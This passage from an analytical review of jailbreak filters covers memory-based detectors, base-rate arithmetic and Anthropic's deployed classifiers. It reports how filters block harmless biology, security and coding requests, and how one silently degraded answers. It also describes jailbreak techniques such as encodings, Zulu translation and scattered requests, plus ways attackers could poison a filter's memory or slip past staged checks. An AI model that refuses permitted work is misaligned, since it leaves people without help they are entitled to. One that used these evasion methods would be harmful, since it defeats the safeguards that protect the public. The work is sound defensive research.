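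A learned space therefore makes coverage much easier when something indicates where to put the detectors, but it does not guarantee coverage. Fang and colleagues prove that their method rejects unfamiliar images near a known class if every such image lies close to one of the descriptions, but it is doubtful that this condition holds. When the full system accepted 95 percent of familiar images, it also accepted 28.5 percent of the unfamiliar ones in ImageNet-O. Nobody had chosen those images to get past this system, whereas someone writing a jailbreak would look for whatever the descriptions had left out.

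Manifold Trajectory Kinetics doesn't have to cover all of nonself, but it still needs good examples of harmless and harmful requests. Surprisingly few are enough, since its average AUROC on three attacks was 0.84 with 200 of each and 0.94 with 800, and larger sets did slightly worse. The choice of examples mattered about as much as their number. With the same harmful requests, the AUROC was 0.93 when Zhang and colleagues took the harmless ones from Dolly and 0.82 when they took them from UltraChat, a collection of conversations.

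## Jailbreak filters that remember past attacks (2024–2026)

Manifold Trajectory Kinetics compares each prompt with a fixed collection of examples, whereas a memory-based filter adds new attacks to its store as they arrive. Designers of such filters often cite immune memory, but the method is closer to signature detection than to anomaly detection. It differs from classic signature matching mainly in not requiring an exact match, so the filter may still recognise a reworded attack.

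A strange but harmless prompt should not trigger such a filter unless it resembles a stored attack. The filter can also explain an alarm by showing which attack the prompt matched, and security analysts valued this kind of explanation in the rules they had written for their own networks. But someone or something has to recognise each new kind of attack the first time, and every later verdict depends on the store being correct.

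### One example and a thousand imitations

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) suggested in *Rapid Response* that AI companies watch for new jailbreaks and quickly block others like them, rather than try to build a filter that blocks every jailbreak. They assume that a company can recognise a harmful answer after sending it, for example with a check that is too slow to run during the conversation. The first attacker therefore succeeds, much as a detector that responds to damage has to wait for some damage to occur.

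They tested the idea with six known jailbreak strategies. In the basic test, the defence received one successful jailbreak of each kind. A language model summarised how the example worked and then wrote imitations of it aimed at other harmful requests, about 1,000 for each strategy. Peng and colleagues tried five ways of using this material:

- a language model writes text patterns that match the attacks, and revises them until they match few prompts from a fixed harmless set;
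- a guard model, which reads prompts before the main model does, receives further training on the attacks;
- a simple classifier learns to separate attacks from harmless prompts by their embeddings, lists of numbers that represent their meaning;
- the guard model sees the five stored attacks most similar to the new prompt;
- a language model writes a protective instruction to add to the end of users' prompts.

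The text patterns are signatures in the old sense, and checking them against harmless prompts serves the same purpose as the thymus. The patterns cut the success rate of attacks with the same form as the example more than fifteenfold, but worked much less well on modified attacks. Retraining the guard worked best, reducing successful attacks of the same form by 99.6 percent and modified ones by 93.6 percent.

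The imitations accounted for much of this. Across both tests, 12 percent of attacks succeeded when the guard was retrained on only the original examples, repeated many times, compared with 1.3 percent when the training included 1,000 imitations per strategy.

The modified attacks still closely resembled the ones the guard had seen. One strategy hid requests in a Caesar cipher (which shifts each letter along the alphabet) or in numerical character codes, and the modified version used Morse code. Another asked the model to complete a table or a computer program, and the modified version asked it to complete a paragraph. Peng and colleagues did not test whether a guard trained on five strategies would stop a sixth, as it would need to when someone invents a new one. They also warned that attackers who know how the defence works may be able to exploit it.

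All five methods made the system refuse more harmless prompts, though retraining the guard added very few refusals. The harmless prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real questions to ChatGPT. Automatic tools had first removed inappropriate content, and probably many pseudo-malicious prompts with it. The guard had also trained on other WildChat prompts, which Peng and colleagues acknowledge partly explains its good result.

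### An immune memory of hidden states

The defence in *Rapid Response* learns from attacks that a separate check has already identified. *Immunity Memory-Based Jailbreak Detection* (Leng, Zhang and Zhang, 2025) describes a filter that labels new prompts itself and learns while it runs. Leng, Zhang and Zhang first called it the Multi-Agent Adaptive Guard (MAAG), then renamed it the Immune Memory Adaptive Guard (IMAG) in the revised version of their article, *From static to adaptive*.

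The original version works as follows:

1. The protected model reads the prompt, and the filter takes the hidden state at the last token. It uses the layer at which stored attacks and stored harmless prompts differ most.
2. The filter finds the most similar stored attacks and the most similar stored harmless prompts, and averages each group. It gives the prompt the label of whichever average is closer.
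3. A separate language model, GPT-4o mini, drafts a reply with this label in view. A second agent, which uses the same model, checks whether the draft helps with something harmful or refuses something harmless. If it does either, the first agent tries again.
4. The filter gives its final verdict and adds the prompt's hidden states to its memory of attacks or of harmless prompts.

The second step measures closeness by cosine similarity, which Fang and colleagues also used for images. Suppose a prompt has a similarity of 0.41 to the average attack and 0.43 to the average harmless prompt (the figures are invented). The filter labels it harmless, although it is not much like either. The filter has no third label for a prompt unlike anything in memory, so it can label an unfamiliar attack harmless merely because the attack is slightly closer to the average harmless prompt.

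The drafting agent is supposed to catch such cases. Leng and colleagues compare it to a dendritic cell, which takes in a germ to identify it, but the agent has little else in common with the dendritic cell algorithm. New entries first go into a short-term memory that the filter does not search. Only new kinds of attack and "high-quality instances" move to the long-term memory.

### Results on six attacks

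Leng and colleagues tested MAAG on five open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. They used six kinds of attack, with 850 prompts of each. GCG adds a garbled suffix, AutoDAN evolves role-play prompts, and PAIR has one language model rewrite a request until another complies. DrAttack splits a request into harmless-looking parts. The last two disguise it, either by encoding it in Base64, which turns text into a string of letters, digits and a few symbols, or by translating it into Zulu. MAAG caught the following percentages:

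| Protected model | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | DrAttack | Base64 | Zulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 98 | 95 | 93 | 86 | 95 | 92 |
| Vicuna-7B | 96 | 94 | 88 | 84 | 91 | 19 |
| Vicuna-13B | 99 | 99 | 98 | 98 | 91 | 65 |
| Llama2-7B | 99 | 98 | 76 | 65 | 60 | 19 |
| Llama3-8B | 98 | 96 | 78 | 96 | 100 | 32 |

The average of these 30 results is 83 percent, but the abstract gives 98 percent, and the abstract of the revised version gives 94 percent. The best scores listed for *From static to adaptive* match those in the original article for every attack, so the main results have probably not changed. In the original, 94 percent is the average for Mistral-7B, the model on which the filter did best.

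MAAG did very well on GCG and AutoDAN, but its results on Zulu ranged from 19 to 92 percent. Llama Guard, a classifier from Meta that does not learn while running, caught more of the Zulu attacks on three of the five models. MAAG's memory relies on the protected model's hidden states, so the filter may have little to compare if that model represents Zulu poorly.

### What the memory contributed

Leng and colleagues also tested parts of the system separately, with Llama2-7B as the protected model. The percentages of attacks caught were:

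| Version | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | DrAttack | Base64 | Zulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory alone | 76 | 95 | 72 | 55 | 0 | 3 |
| Agents alone, GPT-4o mini | 93 | 96 | 57 | 75 | 88 | 16 |
| Memory and agents, GPT-4o mini | 99 | 98 | 76 | 65 | 60 | 19 |
| Agents alone, GPT-4 | 97 | 96 | 70 | 76 | 97 | 34 |

Memory alone caught 95 percent of AutoDAN attacks, which tend to resemble one another, but almost none of the disguised ones. Leng and colleagues do not specify what the store contained at the start, so it is unclear how far this result applies to memory in general. If the store held no Base64 attacks, the 0 percent detection rate for them shows that the filter could not recognise a disguise it had no stored example of. If it did hold some, the hidden states must have been a poor basis for comparing attacks.

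Adding memory to the agents improved detection of four of the six kinds of attack, most of all PAIR, where detection rose from 57 to 76 percent. But detection fell from 75 to 65 percent for DrAttack and from 88 to 60 percent for Base64. Average detection across all six was 71 percent without the memory and 70 percent with it. Leng and colleagues nevertheless write that removing the memory caused a drop "across the board".

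The losses probably occurred because the agents receive the memory's label. Memory alone labelled every Base64 attack harmless, and these wrong labels may have misled agents that would otherwise have caught the attacks. A signature detector avoids this problem if its users treat the absence of a match as no information, whereas MAAG converts it into a "harmless" label.

A better language model helped more than the memory did. GPT-4 without any memory caught 78 percent of attacks on average and beat the full system on three of the six kinds of attack, including both disguised ones. Leng and colleagues did not test GPT-4 with the memory. GPT-4 was an old model when the article appeared in December 2025, so a newer one might have made the memory even less important. The memory could still be useful for stopping familiar attacks with little computation before they reach the agents.

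In the original design, every prompt goes to the agents. Leng and colleagues write that the filter adds about 10 seconds per query, but their overhead table implies about 3 seconds, compared with 0.75 for Llama Guard. Either delay would be noticeable in a conversation. The revised version apparently addresses this by having the memory intercept known attacks and simulating replies only for ambiguous, unfamiliar prompts. If the memory also no longer advises the agents on prompts it does not recognise, this version might prevent the losses on Base64 and DrAttack.

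### A test with no harmless prompts

The main results give an F1 score beside each accuracy. F1 combines precision *p* and detection rate *d*:

F1 = 2*pd* / (*p* + *d*).

If a test contains only attacks, no alarm can be false, so precision is 1 as long as the filter catches anything. Accuracy, the share of correct verdicts, is then the same as the detection rate. Writing *a* for both gives

F1 = 2*a* / (1 + *a*).

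All 30 of MAAG's F1 scores and most of its competitors' fit this formula, allowing for rounding. For example, an accuracy of 0.60 gives 1.20/1.60, or 0.75, and an accuracy of 0.19 gives 0.32, as Leng and colleagues report. The F1 score therefore adds no information to the accuracy, and a filter that refused every prompt would score 100 percent on both.

Several competitors also have an accuracy of zero on some attacks. In a test where half the prompts were harmless, a filter that never raised an alarm would score 50 percent. To score zero, it would have to get every harmless prompt wrong as well. (The perplexity filter's F1 scores do not fit the formula and imply a few false alarms, so Leng and colleagues may have calculated them differently.)

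They did test harmless prompts separately, using three collections, and report that MAAG rarely flagged them. This is better evidence, but the collections contain only 100 to 200 harmless prompts each, or 500 in all. Even if MAAG had flagged none of them, its actual false-positive rate could be as high as 0.6 percent. At that rate, a service that received a million harmless prompts a day would refuse 6,000 of them.

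### A memory of concepts

A filter can also start with descriptions of harm instead of recorded attacks. In *JailDAM*, Nian, Zhu and colleagues (2025) built one for models that accept images, mainly to stop attacks that hide a harmful request inside a picture. They asked GPT-4o to turn a policy on harmful content into short concepts, 40 for each category. The concepts for privacy violations include "tracking pixels" and "phishing attempts".

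CLIP, a model that places images and descriptions in the same space, compares each new input with every concept to produce a profile of similarities. An autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct data, trains only on the profiles of safe inputs. It reconstructs familiar profiles well, so a large reconstruction error raises an alarm.

JailDAM therefore needs no examples of attacks for training. Although it has a memory, it is partly an anomaly-based filter, because it looks for inputs with an unusual relationship to known kinds of harm. For instance, a safe question about phishing may closely match the concept of phishing but still have a profile similar to those of other safe phishing questions.

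The memory changes during use. When an input triggers an update, the filter subtracts a weighted sum of the closest concepts from the input's representation, aiming to keep only what the existing concepts do not cover. It then writes the remainder over the concept it has used least.

Nian and colleagues give two conflicting accounts of when the filter updates its memory. In their overview, it does so when an input is unlike the stored concepts, but in the detailed method it does so when the input strongly matches one. The filter doesn't check whether the input is really an attack under either rule. The first rule would store unfamiliar inputs, harmful or not, and the second would mostly store inputs that resemble a known harm, including pseudo-malicious ones.

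Updating raised the AUROC on three collections of attacks, from 0.90 to 0.95, from 0.84 to 0.94, and from 0.85 to 0.87. The size of the gain is uncertain because the main results give 0.95 for the third collection instead of 0.87. All the harmless inputs came from one other source, so the filter may also have learned to tell the sources apart.

The tests contained far more attacks than a public service would receive. Attacks made up about 76, 33 and 59 percent of the three tests, judging by the average precision of a competing filter that performed no better than chance. The average precision of such a filter equals the share of attacks in the test. The inputs that rewrote the memory were therefore often attacks, but in ordinary use nearly all of them would be harmless.

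### Mistakes that enter the memory

*Test-Time Immunization* (2025) takes automatic learning further than MAAG does. When its detector flags a jailbreak, the system stores the prompt with a refusal and uses such pairs to strengthen the protected model. It also retrains the detector on the cases it has flagged, along with a fixed set of examples that limits how far the detector can drift. The four approaches differ most in what they store and in how they label it:

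| Approach | What it stores | How it labels new entries | How it catches variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Attacks and about 1,000 imitations per strategy | By checking the model's answers afterwards | Training on the imitations |
| Leng and colleagues | Hidden states of attacks and harmless prompts | By the verdict of two agents | Similar hidden states |
| Nian and colleagues | Descriptions of harm, later parts of new inputs | It does not; a similarity score triggers storage | Similar profiles |
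| *Test-Time Immunization* | Flagged prompts with refusals | By its own detector | Retraining the model and the detector |

If a filter stores whatever it flags, the share of correct entries in its attack memory equals its precision. Axelsson's base-rate argument therefore applies to the memory as well as the alarms. For example, if one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, a filter that catches 90 percent of attacks and flags 1 percent of harmless prompts would store 90 attacks and 999 harmless prompts out of every 100,000 prompts. About 92 percent of the entries in its attack memory would be harmless prompts.

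Each wrong entry can then cause more false alarms, because similar harmless prompts now match a stored "attack". The filter flags and stores those too, which makes further false alarms more likely. The first mistake remains unless a person or an independent check corrects it.

A filter that also remembers harmless prompts can store missed attacks as harmless examples. On Llama2-7B, MAAG missed 81 percent of the Zulu attacks. If it had moved all of these, about 690 attacks, into its long-term memory as harmless prompts, later attacks in Zulu would have looked even safer. MAAG's short-term memory is meant to prevent this, but the decision about what to keep still relies on the agents that missed the attack. The checking agent is also instructed to prefer refusal when it is uncertain whether a prompt is a jailbreak, which makes harmless prompts more likely to enter the attack memory.

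The memory learns from whatever users send, so an attacker can exploit either error without breaking into the system. Disguised attacks that pass as harmless could teach the filter to accept similar ones, and harmless text written to resemble an attack could teach it to refuse a whole category of legitimate questions. Hofmeyr and Forrest had already tried to prevent the first problem in LISYS. Leng and colleagues mention contamination as a reason for the short-term memory but report no test in which anyone tried to mislead the filter.

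LISYS created a memory detector only after a person had confirmed the attack. Nobody could confirm every alarm on a large chat service, but a person could check a sample, or one example from each group of similar entries. A safeguard that takes less human work is to compare each new entry with a fixed, carefully checked set of harmless prompts and reject the entry if it matches too many of them. Peng and colleagues did this with their text patterns, and Slips proposes it for network attacks. It would not help with kinds of harmless prompts that are missing from the set.

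The operator also needs a way to find and remove bad entries later. Kaczmarek's *COG-IMMUNE Toward a Cognitive Immune System for Large Language Models* proposes compact records that would reveal any tampering, along with restrictions on the system's actions that tighten as risk rises. Such records could help trace a bad entry to the prompt that caused it. But COG-IMMUNE is still a plan. It defines measures such as the time taken to detect and contain an attack, but has no results yet.

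### Growth and forgetting

An attack memory can grow very large before computation becomes a problem. Comparing one hidden state of 4,096 numbers with a million stored ones takes about 4 billion multiplications, fewer than a 7-billion-parameter model performs to process one token. Storage is a little more demanding, because MAAG chooses its layer by comparing the stored examples at every layer and may have to keep them all. With 32 layers and two bytes per number, a million entries would take up about 262 gigabytes.

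The effect of growth on accuracy is less clear. Leng and colleagues ran repeated rounds of attacks and measured detection after one, five and ten rounds. Detection improved steadily when MAAG could update its memory and stayed flat otherwise. If the rounds reused the same prompts, the improvement mainly shows that the filter recognises attacks it has already seen, as Hofmeyr's test did for LISYS. Ten rounds are also too few to show what happens after years of use.

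Nian and colleagues varied the number of concepts per category before any updates. Performance rose sharply from 5 to 15 concepts, then levelled off until 40, and fell slightly between 40 and 100. Adding memory therefore does not always help, although a list of concepts written in advance may behave differently from a store of real attacks.

MAAG's memory of harmless prompts could also outgrow its memory of attacks. If one prompt in 1,000 is an attack and the filter stores the same fraction of both kinds, the harmless memory grows about 1,000 times as fast. A new attack then becomes more likely to have close neighbours among the stored harmless prompts. Storing equal numbers of each would prevent this, but the filter would have to discard most of the harmless prompts it receives.

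Discarding entries has its own risks. JailDAM keeps its memory the same size by overwriting its least-used concept, which may describe a rare but very serious harm. The new entry's usage count also resets. If it resets to zero, the entry is immediately the least used, and the next update will erase it unless the filter uses it first. The filter could then keep overwriting the same slot while most of its original concepts stay unchanged.

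MAAG could lose its whole memory when a company replaces its model. Leng and colleagues chose to store hidden states instead of the prompts' text because hidden states are faster to search. But hidden states are meaningful only within the model that produced them, so the old ones cannot be compared with new prompts. If the company kept the original text, it could run every stored prompt through the new model and rebuild the memory. Peng and colleagues already store text, so they could use the same examples to train a new guard.

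## Jailbreak filters in public services (2025–2026)

Most of the filters that AI companies describe using in public chat services are classifiers trained on labelled examples of harmful and harmless text in a few named subjects, such as chemical weapons. They don't measure how unusual a prompt is or search a memory of past attacks, so they should let through a strange question about gardening but block a fluent request for a nerve agent. Although they aren't anomaly detectors, they also have to find a few attacks among a great many harmless messages.

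Anthropic has published refusal rates, computing requirements and red-team results for several versions of its filter, and nearly all of these figures are its own. A red team attacks a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses before real attackers do.

### Training from written rules

In January 2025, Sharma, Tong and colleagues described the first version in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They began with a "constitution", a plain-English list of what the filter should allow and block. For chemical weapons, the filter should allow explanations of the properties of household chemicals but block instructions for purifying restricted ones. A language model without safety training then wrote questions and answers for every category. Programs translated and reworded these examples and combined them with known jailbreaks.

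The researchers used the results to train two classifiers, one that reads the prompt and one that reads the answer as the model writes it. After every token, the second classifier estimates how likely the full answer is to be harmful, and it stops the answer if the estimate passes a limit. Because both classifiers learn from harmful as well as harmless examples, they resemble the spam filters that Sommer and Paxson contrasted with anomaly detectors.

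For the main test, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets detailed answers to nearly every harmful question in a subject. About 183 people made serious attempts, spending an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours. None of the 113 reports they submitted contained answers to all ten target questions, even at half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the filter also refused about 44 percent of the traffic on Claude's website.

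A later version was far more usable. It refused an extra 19 of 5,000 real conversations (0.38 percent) and added 23.7 percent to the cost of running the model. In automated tests, it cut the jailbreak success rate from 86 to 4.4 percent, according to Anthropic's summary.

The red team spent its 3,000 hours on an earlier filter than the one with the 0.38 percent figure. It never attacked the later version, whose rules covered only chemical weapons. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the wider rules from the red-team test, which also cover biological, nuclear and radiological weapons, the false-positive rate on real traffic was about 1.74 percent. They also found that false positives rose more noticeably on questions about chemistry than on traffic in general.

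### A cheap check before an expensive one

*Constitutional Classifiers++* describes two weaknesses that further testing revealed in this design. Attackers could scatter the pieces of a harmful request through a long harmless text, so the prompt looked innocent. They could also have Claude disguise its answer so that it made no sense without the question. Both tricks made Claude less capable. On a set of difficult science questions, its accuracy fell from 74 percent to 49 percent with one such attack and to 32 percent with another. But the loss varied so much that attackers could probably find versions that weakened Claude less.

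Anthropic's solution was a classifier that reads the answer together with the question. Red-teamers found fewer serious weaknesses in it per attempt, but it needed 50 percent more compute than the old pair. The final version reduces compute by checking in two stages. A linear probe on Claude's internal activations screens every exchange, and only suspicious ones go to a separate classifier. The final score is a weighted average of the two classifiers' scores, with slightly more weight on the probe.

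The probe adds almost no computation because Claude has already computed the numbers it uses. A probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for even a small separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. Anthropic puts the whole system's additional computation at about 1 percent.

From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, the company ran the system in a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, scoring real traffic without blocking any of it. The probe passed about 5.5 percent of traffic to the second stage, and the system would have refused 0.05 percent. *Constitutional Classifiers++* compares this with 0.38 percent a year earlier, but the two-stage design explains little of the improvement, since an updated filter with the old design, tested for the same paper, refused 0.073 percent. The main benefit of the new design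 was that it needed only 3.5 percent as much computation as the old one.

It is less clear how much harder the new system is to break. In about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, red-teamers found one serious weakness, defined as an attack that gets reasonably detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions. They had found 13 in 695,000 attempts on the old design. At the old rate, 198,000 attempts would turn up between three and four, and would turn up one or none by luck about 12 percent of the time. The new system is probably stronger, but a single discovery is limited evidence.

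No one in the paid programme found a universal jailbreak for the new system. No one in the programme found one for an earlier two-stage version either, but outside experts later broke that version with considerable effort and automated tools. Attackers who adapt to a published defence tend to find a way past it eventually.

OpenAI also uses two stages, according to *Constitutional Classifiers++*. The first is a fast classifier that checks only whether the content is about biology, whereas Anthropic's probe looks for harmful exchanges from the start. A topic check sends all biology homework to the second stage, which is acceptable as long as the second stage clears it. Google's report on defending Gemini, discussed earlier, concerns prompt injection, so it has no comparable figures for jailbreaks.

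### A million prompts

Axelsson's argument about rare attacks also applies to chat. Suppose, for illustration, that a service receives a million prompts and 100 of them are attacks. A filter with a detection rate of 95 percent and a false-positive rate of 5 percent, about what the better research filters achieve, catches 95 attacks and raises about 50,000 false alarms, so only one alarm in 527 is real. Lowering the false-positive rate to 0.05 percent reduces the false alarms to about 500, and nearly one alarm in six is then real.

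A second check can close this gap without being nearly as accurate. If it reads only the 50,000 or so prompts that the first check flagged, and wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless ones, about 500 false alarms remain. If it also recognises 95 percent of the attacks that reach it, the two checks together catch 90 of the 100 attacks.

This calculation assumes that a harmless prompt that fooled the first check is no more likely than any other to fool the second. In practice, a toxicologist's question may look dangerous to both. The table shows what happens if the second check repeats more of the first one's mistakes:

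| First check's false alarms that the second repeats | False alarms left | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 500 | 15% |
| 10% | 5,000 | 1.8% |
| 20% | 10,000 | 0.9% |

In all three rows, the second check could have a false-positive rate of 1 percent across the million prompts. In the last row, all 10,000 of its mistakes fall on prompts the first check had already flagged. Testing each check separately would not reveal the difference between the rows.

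Judging by Anthropic's figures, its second stage probably removes most of the first stage's errors. If 5.5 percent of all traffic reaches the second stage and the system refuses 0.05 percent of all traffic, about one escalated exchange in 110 ends in a refusal. The 0.05 percent also includes any real attacks, so the false-positive rate may be lower.

However, the company's evidence that the probe and the classifier make different mistakes comes from jailbreak attempts. It shows that they tend to miss different attacks, but not how often they flag the same harmless questions. The probe did flag more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers, so many of the first stage's errors may be on scientists' requests.

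Attackers can also exploit checking in stages, because an attack that the first stage misses never reaches the second. This is why the probe has to escalate so much harmless traffic.

### Blocking whole subjects

The refusal rate of 0.05 percent applies to a filter for questions about weapons. In June 2026, Anthropic released a much more capable model in two forms. Claude Mythos 5 went to a few vetted organisations, and Claude Fable 5, the same model with additional classifiers, went to everyone. The new classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing one. If a classifier raises an alarm, the older, weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user receives a notice.

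At the launch, Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. That figure is hard to compare with the earlier rate of 0.05 percent of queries, because one session can contain many queries. If sessions averaged 20 queries and each affected session had only one fallback, 5 percent of sessions would be 0.25 percent of queries, five times the earlier rate.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that the cybersecurity filter uses the same two stages. The company started the filter's training data with examples of harmful exchanges, then added imitations of the jailbreaks that worried it most and attacks written by automated red-teamers. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model works on its own, since those allow the most abuse. Paid attackers found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, although the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards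 one in a short initial test.

Three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on both models, and Anthropic suspended access to them. Researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this was a minor breach, because weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. The company nevertheless trained a new classifier, which blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. This quick repair resembles the rapid response that Peng and colleagues had proposed.

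Many of the false alarms were deliberate. Anthropic set the classifiers to block some requests that it knew were probably harmless, and made this "safety margin" wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. An attack that only slightly confuses the filter then unlocks a request in the margin instead of a dangerous one. A wider margin also means that harmless users have to tolerate more blocked requests.

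### Who gets blocked

Biologists fared worst, because Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. The company said in August that it had expected many false positives. Business Insider's *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 Safeguards Block Requests on Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that Claude switched to the weaker model when a reporter asked about types of cancer and how misinformation about cancer spreads online. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the range of affected questions "sometimes comically" broad.

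Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an update for which the company consulted experts, rewrote the classifier's rules to allow more harmless uses, and retrained it. In Anthropic's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85 percent. Unless the new classifier misses many dangerous requests, roughly six in seven of the earlier fallbacks must have been for questions Anthropic later decided were acceptable. People should now have less trouble asking about symptoms or laboratory results. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked, so the model was still unsuitable for professional biology research.

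Security workers have a similar problem. In July, Anthropic published a list that sorts their requests by risk. The filter is meant to block penetration testing, in which a company hires someone to break into its own systems, because the same work would help a criminal. It also blocks a large fraction of lower-risk requests, such as scanning publicly accessible systems. It should allow debugging, configuring intrusion detection systems and the analysis done in security operations centres, where staff check a network's false alarms, but its safety margin can lead it to block these too.

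The blocks can also affect work unrelated to security. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September, it published scores for the model with and without the safeguards. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the software blogger paddo (2026) points out that the cybersecurity filter lowered the model's score by 5.1 points on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks, although the affected tasks involved no cybersecurity. In the model's system card, Anthropic reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch but acknowledges that the safeguards still trigger more often than those of its less capable Opus 5.

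These accounts show what kinds of user the filters block wrongly, but not how many. Users can report a mistake only if they know about it. One of Fable 5's original safeguards made answers less useful, without any notice, when users asked for help developing competing language models. Simon Willison reports that after an outcry, Anthropic apologised and made the fallback visible.

### What is easier than on a network

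The first stage of a chat filter can work with a precision so low that it would make a network detector useless, because a language model can reread the flagged prompts. It can reread 50,000 prompts at modest cost, more than the number of alarms Axelsson's security officer could have investigated in a day, and it does not start dismissing alarms after the first thousand turn out to be false.

The harm from a false alarm also falls on a user instead of an analyst, so the chance that the filter refuses a harmless prompt matters more than the number of false alarms for each real one. At a false-positive rate of 0.05 percent, the filter refuses one in 2,000 harmless prompts, whether attacks are common or rare. Precision, the share of alarms that are real, becomes important again if the company wants to take more serious action, such as closing the user's account.

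An answer from a weaker model does less harm than a refusal, so the company can set the filter more strictly. But the weaker model must then also withstand attacks. According to paddo, every successful attack in Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1 ran on this fallback model.

A chat service can also combine evidence from many prompts. If a filter flags 0.05 percent of harmless prompts at random, a user who sends 200 of them in a month has about a one in 6,500 chance of setting off three or more false alarms. If the filter also detects 95 percent of attacks, someone who makes 20 attacks sets off about 19 alarms. Anthropic keeps all traffic to Fable 5 for 30 days, partly to find attacks spread over many requests. Red-teamers made more than 50,000 attempts for each serious weakness they found, and that much activity should be easy to notice unless the attacker spreads it across many accounts.

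Counting alarms per account works best for people whose harmless questions seldom trigger the filter. Some users set off far more false alarms than others because of the subjects they ask about. If the filter flags 5 percent of a toxicologist's harmless questions, 200 such questions a month produce ten false alarms, and the account starts to look like an attacker's.

The most important difference is that the service can inspect the answer before the user sees all of it. When a jailbreak asks for dangerous instructions, the instructions are the direct evidence of harm that detectors based on danger theory lacked. In a test by Sharma and colleagues on prompts from their red team, about 14 percent of attacks succeeded against Claude's safety training alone. Checking the prompt reduced this to 2 percent, and also checking the answer reduced it to 0.5 percent. Even a jailbreak unlike anything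 in the training data works only if the answer contains the forbidden information in some form.

However, an answer check cannot identify the person asking. The same exploit code is useful to an intruder and to an engineer testing a company's defences, and Anthropic writes that the difference lies in "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". It therefore checks the person separately. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published in November, Anthropic keeps the strong biology and cybersecurity filters on Fable and invites organisations in those fields to apply for Mythos. Network administrators had reduced false alarms in much the same way, by recording what each machine was for. But a student, a freelance security tester or a worried patient may have no organisation to apply through and so have to use the filtered model.
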